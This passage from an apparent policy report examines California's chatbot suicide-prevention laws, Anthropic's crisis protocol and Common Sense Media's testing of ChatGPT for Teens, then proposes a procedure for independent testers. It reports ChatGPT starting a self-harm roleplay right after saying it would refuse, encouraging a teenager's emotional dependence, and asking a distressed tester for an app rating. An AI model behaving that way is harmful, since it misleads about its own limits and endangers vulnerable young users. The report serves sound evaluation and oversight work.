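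The operator of such a chatbot may let it engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

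From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report has to include:

- the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions

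The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If an operator makes its detector more sensitive, referrals could double in a year even if no more users were in distress. A fall could mean that fewer people needed help or that the chatbot missed more of them. Readers would need to know how many people used the chatbot and how well the detector worked, but the law doesn't require either figure.

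SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It doesn't define the phrase or require operators to name the evidence or the people who assessed it. One company might base its detector on a questionnaire that clinicians have tested for years, and another on labels its own staff wrote after reading some research, and both could call their methods evidence-based. A published opinion from a suicide specialist would help readers tell the methods apart, but the law doesn't require operators to consult one.

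An operator also cannot publish the experts' advice in its annual report, which may contain only the listed information. The advice would have to appear in the published protocol or elsewhere on the company's website.

An earlier version of the bill would have revealed more about failures. It required reports on how often a chatbot itself brought up suicidal ideation or actions with a user, according to *SB 243* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that July. That figure would have come closer to counting the chatbot's mistakes than the number of referrals does. The July version also required regular independent third-party audits and a public summary of the results. A psychiatrists' group supported the bill at that stage, and a coalition of technology trade organisations opposed it. The law that the governor signed does not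 include the reporting requirement, the audits or the public summary.

### Anthropic's protocol

Anthropic's published protocol on suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm is the kind of document SB 243 requires. It uses much of the law's language without referring to the law. It has a section on "evidence-based methods" and a warning that the service may not suit some minors, which SB 243 separately requires of operators. These similarities don't settle whether Claude legally counts as a companion chatbot, since a company can follow a rule as a precaution.

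The protocol explains in some detail what users will see. In Anthropic's consumer app, automated systems look for signs that someone may be thinking about suicide or self-harm. If they find any, the crisis banner appears with helplines for the user's region. It can also appear when someone asks how to help a friend in distress or is writing fiction in which suicide is a major theme. Claude is meant to stay supportive while encouraging the person to contact other people. Anthropic also has an internal procedure for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a user report.

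Readers learn much less about the experts. Anthropic attributes its approach partly to "in-house subject matter expertise" and "consultation with various external partners", but the only partner it names is ThroughLine, and only as the route to helplines. The protocol doesn't mention IASP, though Anthropic may have written it before the two began working together.

Specialists could disagree about several of the protocol's choices. For example, showing the banner to novelists may help someone who is using a story to describe their own plans, but it may also teach people who write about suicide every day to ignore it. Anthropic doesn't say whether a clinician recommended this choice, whether anyone objected, or what evidence it was based on. A company can therefore publish a clear and useful protocol while disclosing almost nothing about how outside experts influenced it.

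### Adam's Law and independent audits

California went further on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported the law that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Adam's Law replaces the duties that SB 243 imposed on operators who know that a user is a minor. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that an operator that allows children must assess the risks to them in writing before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must also document the measures it takes to reduce those risks. An operator that bans children must publish a general description of how it determines users' ages. Anthropic would have to do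 this if Claude falls under the law.

The law also brings back the independent audits that SB 243 had dropped. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) calls the new law the first in the country to require independent child safety audits and annual risk assessments from chatbot companies. New York passed a law with similar transparency and safety provisions before California passed SB 243, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

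An audit is only useful if the auditor is competent and independent, and two further California laws address this for AI in general. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law is specific to children or mental health, and an auditor who is good at checking software may know little about self-harm.

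An auditor's job also differs from a council's, because an auditor checks a chatbot against existing requirements, while a council can object to the requirements themselves. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company alerts parents whenever its policy calls for it, but a council member might still object that the policy endangers teenagers whose parents are violent.

A company could attach its council's advice and its own reply to the written risk assessment, and give both to the auditor. The auditor could then check whether the company did what it told its council it would do. This would work even for advice that has to stay confidential until launch.

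### A record of one recommendation

A company could publish each recommendation as a record of about a page. It would also need to keep a public index of every question it had put to the council, including those whose records were still confidential. An entry for a confidential record might read "a planned feature for adults, record due by 1 June". Without the index, the company could publish only the recommendations it had followed, and readers could not tell how many others there were.

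The invented record below concerns a chatbot that shows a crisis banner to people writing fiction about suicide. Its council has ten members.

**Recommendation 7: the crisis banner and fiction**

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, 3 March | Should the banner appear whenever an adult asks for help with a story about suicide, or only when the writer also seems to be at risk? |
| Evidence given to members | 200 simulated conversations; the number of banners shown each month; the share of users who open one |
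| Advice, 17 March | Show it every time, and keep helping with the story. Six members in favour, three against. One member did not vote because she advises a company that sells crisis software. |
| Dissent | People who write about suicide regularly will stop noticing the banner and may ignore it when they need it. The three members expect the share of users who open it to fall within three months. |
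| Company's reply, 31 March, from the head of safety | Accepted in part. The banner will appear once in each conversation about such a story, and again if the writer seems to be at risk. Repeating it after every message would make the dissenters' prediction more likely to come true. |
| Left out at the company's request | The signs that the detector uses to identify a writer at risk. This does not affect the council's reasons. |
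| Date of review | 30 June. If the share of users who open the banner has fallen by more than a quarter, the company will bring the question back to the council. |

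## Checking whether the product became safer

Having an expert council does not show that a company's product is safe. The company could follow every recommendation and still release a chatbot that fails teenagers, because the advice may be wrong or the engineers may implement it badly. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) lists the company's expert council and the Global Physician Network among the partners that help evaluate its safeguards, but gives no results on how well those safeguards work.

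Better evidence comes from tests by people the company didn't choose. They need to test the product the public uses, not just the model, because alerts to parents, for example, also depend on detection software and human reviewers. They also need to test the behaviours the experts advised on, since a chatbot that teaches algebra well can still respond badly to a teenager in crisis.

The most detailed test of this kind so far concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until outside tests show that the promised protections work.

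### How the institute tested ChatGPT for Teens

The institute had already tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August. It ran the same prompts again after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half in each period.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each response named a crisis helpline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. Four experts, including practising psychiatrists and a paediatrician, separately judged the quality of the responses.

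Choosing the 201 prompts beforehand prevented the testers from deciding what counted as a failure after reading the answers. But the institute didn't calculate how often its experts agreed. Clinicians often disagree about chatbot responses, so three other psychiatrists might have chosen different prompts.

The institute acknowledges that the comparison also can't isolate the effect of the teen version, because the underlying model may have changed between the two periods. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

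### Missed referrals and protections that held

**Responses to the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource**

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
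| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed about 52 of the 201 referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary (26 per cent), up from about 46 before. A difference of six could easily be chance, since a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently on another day. The number of responses with a helpline fell by about 20, which is harder to explain by chance.

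The results varied by subject. The share of responses about depression that named a helpline fell from 63 to 3 per cent. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88 to 77 per cent, although the share that offered some kind of resource stayed at 88 per cent. For drug use, the share that named a helpline improved from 4 to 58 per cent. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one according to the psychiatrists, and a teenager who sees a helpline number that often may stop noticing it.

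Clinicians with different approaches may disagree about how serious a missed referral is. The institute counted a reply as a miss if it urged a girl to tell her mother but named no doctor or helpline. A clinician who prefers to keep a distressed teenager talking might object less to that reply, but would probably want the chatbot to ask questions. Before the launch, nearly every response to these prompts contained at least one question, such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13 per cent did.

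Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused all requests for explicitly romantic or sexual roleplay. It did not give a 13-year-old a minimum number of calories or help her hide her behaviour from her mother, and it identified her fluttering heartbeat after purging as a sign of danger. The expert panel judged much of the content clinically sound.

Other protections only partly worked. ChatGPT told one tester it wouldn't act out a scene in which a woman threatened herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch. Under OpenAI's rules for teenagers, ChatGPT shouldn't encourage emotional dependence.

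OpenAI's own results are more favourable. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* contained its first tests dedicated to users under 18, and GPT-6 Astra later improved on all six. The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI says its standard safety tests mainly check whether a model writes anything the company's policies forbid, and the institute also found that ChatGPT generally gave no instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. Most of the failures the institute found in a crisis were omissions, so a reply that refused to give a calorie target but never mentioned a doctor could pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's. OpenAI's tests also score what the model writes, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that an alert reaches a parent.

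### More than a dozen accounts and no alerts

To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no earlier chats and linked each one to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers:

- Amara, 14, who lives with an abusive father and asks for a plan to end her life
- Priya, 13, who asks about self-harm and then disguises the request as a question about cooking
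- Vivian, 17, who has been treated for an eating disorder, is restricting her food and has fainted
- Elise, 16, who makes herself sick after meals and hides it from her family

The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all were explicit from the start. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that this part of the assessment used 607 prompts. None of the accounts produced an alert.

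Sending no alert may have been the right outcome in some cases. In one of the published messages, a girl writes that her father will kill her if ChatGPT contacts him. A careful reviewer might decide not to alert him and look for another way to help. OpenAI left open the question of what to do in such cases when it introduced parental controls. The institute's test could not distinguish a reviewer's decision not to send an alert from a system's failure to notice anything.

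The institute did receive four alerts during its wider testing. Two were sent to the parent before the launch, about a 13-year-old's account on which testers had run 990 prompts over several weeks. One arrived three hours after the first disclosure serious enough to need a crisis resource, and the second arrived three days after that disclosure. The remaining two came after the launch, from a different account, each within an hour of the testing on its subject. Neither of these included the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether it had happened an hour or a week earlier.

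The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after a year of using ChatGPT for homework might be no better protected than Amara.

History is only one possible explanation, because the accounts differed in other ways. The accounts that produced alerts were paid, while those that produced none were free. The paid accounts had probably also had a linked parent for longer. One alert also fits the theory poorly. It came from a test on 28 August, only three days after the second round of testing began, so that account may have had much less history than the institute's phrase "over weeks" suggests.

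### OpenAI's objection and how to settle it

OpenAI offered a simpler explanation after the testing, telling the institute that alerts can't be sent until a parent's account and a teenager's have been linked for about three hours. Ortutay (2026), in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, quotes OpenAI's claim that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the controls were fully active.

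The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusions, as Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* also reports. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* adds that the institute had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. That doesn't answer the objection, because a publicly available feature may not yet be active on a newly linked account.

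It is unclear how many of the accounts that produced no alert were past the three-hour mark when the conversations took place. Suppose alerts reach parents half the time. If two accounts were past that mark, the chance that neither would produce an alert is one in four. If eight were, the chance that none would is 1 in 256. The institute could largely settle this part of the dispute by publishing when it linked each account and when each conversation took place.

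OpenAI shares the blame for the confusion. At the start of August, its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, did not warn of a delay. By late October, a new version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, gave the delay as "up to a few hours". Until then, a mother who linked the accounts one evening because she feared for her son had no way to know she might not get an alert that night.

The Family Online Safety Institute had found similar problems when it tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls in November 2025. Some of the controls took effect late, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

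If the cause is a three-hour delay after linking, it affects a family once, but if the system ignores a first disclosure, it could fail any teenager who hasn't talked about self-harm before. A repeat test can separate the two explanations by varying the time since linking and the account's history independently.

**What a repeat test would find under each explanation**

| Accounts | If only the delay matters | If only a history of sensitive chats matters |
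|---|---|---|
| Linked an hour ago, homework chats only | No alert | No alert |
| Linked an hour ago, earlier chats about self-harm | No alert | Alert |
| Linked two days ago, homework chats only | Alert | No alert |
| Linked two days ago, earlier chats about self-harm | Alert | Alert |

The results in the two middle rows would settle the question. Each row should have at least ten accounts, half free and half paid, with the same script and a fictional parent whom it would be safe to tell. Testers should wait at least a week for alerts, since one earlier alert took three days. They should also know which alerts are switched on at the time. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but didn't switch them on until 10 September, so the lack of an alert about Vivian or Elise before then wouldn't show whether the system had detected anything.

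Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, that would explain only the missing alerts, not the missing referrals, which depend on what ChatGPT writes to the teenager.

### Common Sense Media's ties to AI companies

OpenAI didn't choose the institute for this assessment, but the two have ties. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the web version of the findings, discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates. The institute says it keeps full editorial independence. Ortutay reports that OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders.

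Common Sense Media also helped shape the products it now criticises. OpenAI worked with it on the original parental controls and quoted Robbie Torney, a senior member of Common Sense Media's staff, calling them "a good starting point". Common Sense Media also contributed to the teen safety policies that OpenAI offers other developers, according to OpenAI's *Teen safety policies gpt-oss-safeguard*.

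The institute's verdict was about as harsh as it could be, although these ties would normally raise concerns that it was too gentle. An advocacy group also has reasons to find fault, since alarming results attract attention and support its campaigns. The best protection against either bias is a method that others can repeat. It also helps that Common Sense Media published the questions it wanted answered on the day of the launch, including how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send them. It hadn't tested the product yet, so it can't have picked those questions to suit its results.

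Testers with no ties to the company may be hard to find. OpenAI joined the Family Online Safety Institute in 2026, after the institute had tested OpenAI's parental controls. Such ties are a reason to look more closely at the evidence, just as council members' ties are.

### Tracing a missing alert to its cause

Individual members of OpenAI's council advised it on how to notify parents and on the tone of the messages. If an alert doesn't arrive during a test, that doesn't show that they gave bad advice or that the company ignored them, because an alert can fail at several points.

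**Possible reasons for a missing alert**

| Cause | What would have happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor advice | Members recommended waiting for several worrying conversations | The members' dated advice |
| Rejected advice | Members wanted an alert after one explicit message, but OpenAI set a higher threshold | The advice, the company's reply and the rule it adopted |
| Faulty detection | The rule called for a review, but the software didn't flag the conversation | A log of what the software flagged |
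| A reviewer's decision | The software flagged the conversation, but a trained reviewer decided against an alert | The reviewer's verdict and reason |
| Delay in activation | Alerts were not yet active on the account | The times of linking and activation |

No single document covers all five causes. A reviewer would need a timeline for each account, from when it was linked to when an alert was sent or rejected, along with the council's advice and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI could give the institute the timelines for its test accounts without exposing any real teenager's conversations. The institute could then tell within a day whether the software had missed Amara's messages or a person had read them and decided not to contact her father.

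The published example of the members' advice doesn't cover when to send an alert, so the best public evidence of the advice's effect is in the alerts that arrived. In one, OpenAI told the parent it had detected a prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". The wording is calm and doesn't accuse the child. It might reflect the members' advice, or a staff writer might have chosen it without them.

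A success would be equally hard to attribute to the council. If every account in the next test produced an alert within an hour, the council might have persuaded OpenAI to lower the threshold, or an engineer might have fixed a fault after reading the institute's findings.

Common Sense Media's ratings also aren't a valid measure of the council's first year. The group rated ChatGPT "high risk" in October 2025, nine days after OpenAI announced the council, and "unacceptable" for mental health support in November. The new rating is no better, but the institute has since changed its tests and says the assessments don't directly measure how the product changed.

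### A procedure for reviewers

There is less outside evidence about the other companies' chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*, an overview of the institute's work, lists a "high risk" rating for the version of Gemini for children under 13, but that was an early assessment. No comparable 2026 test of Meta AI or Claude as released products appears to have been published, so nobody outside Meta seems to have checked whether its alerts to parents work. Simulated conversations like those Transluce released in August can test a chatbot's answers but not whether an alert reaches a parent.

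Someone who wanted to fill this gap, or repeat the work on ChatGPT, could proceed as follows:

1. List the behaviours that the experts advised on. For Meta, these would include whether the assistant acknowledges a teenager's feelings before it gives a helpline number. The company should have a chance to correct the list, and to disclose conditions such as an activation delay, before testing starts.

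2. Decide what counts as a pass. The institute required 95 per cent of the necessary referrals, although its director, Tom Siegel, told Indiana Public Media that the figure should be 100. A test of alerts also needs a limit on false alarms. The institute's scripts all contained explicit disclosures, so a system that alerted parents to every conversation would have passed. Adding an ordinary break-up and an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* would expose such a system.

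3. Test long conversations as well as single messages, since OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long ones, as Consumer Reports also notes. Long tests can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, too. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked one of the institute's testers to rate it in the App Store.

4. Use new and old accounts, including some that a teenager has registered with a false age. The institute ran 982 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13 but never switched to the teen version. OpenAI's age prediction also considers how long an account has existed and how its owner uses it, so a test that lasted two months would be fairer, though a 13-year-old would be unprotected in the meantime.

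5. Have outside clinicians rate the responses without knowing which model or version wrote them. Reviewers should shuffle old and new responses together, but raters may still guess. ChatGPT's replies were about half as long after the August launch, for example. Specific criteria of the kind used in VERA-MH would leave less room for such guesses to affect the scores, and the reviewers should publish how often the raters agreed.

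6. Repeat the test after each major release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* reports that one version of that model got worse at handling self-harm prompts that included images. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o and found the newer model more likely to give harmful answers. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Engadget that OpenAI's earlier restrictions "don't work or erode over time". Reviewers can reuse open tests such as the one in apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing*, which includes a teenager who wants to hide self-harm marks before gym class. They should keep some prompts secret, because a company could train its model on the public ones.

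7. Publish the failures, with the date, type of account and age of the link for each. The company should see a draft and be able to correct facts, as OpenAI did with the institute's, but not remove results. If it objects to the method, the reviewers should print the objection and say how many of the results it could affect.
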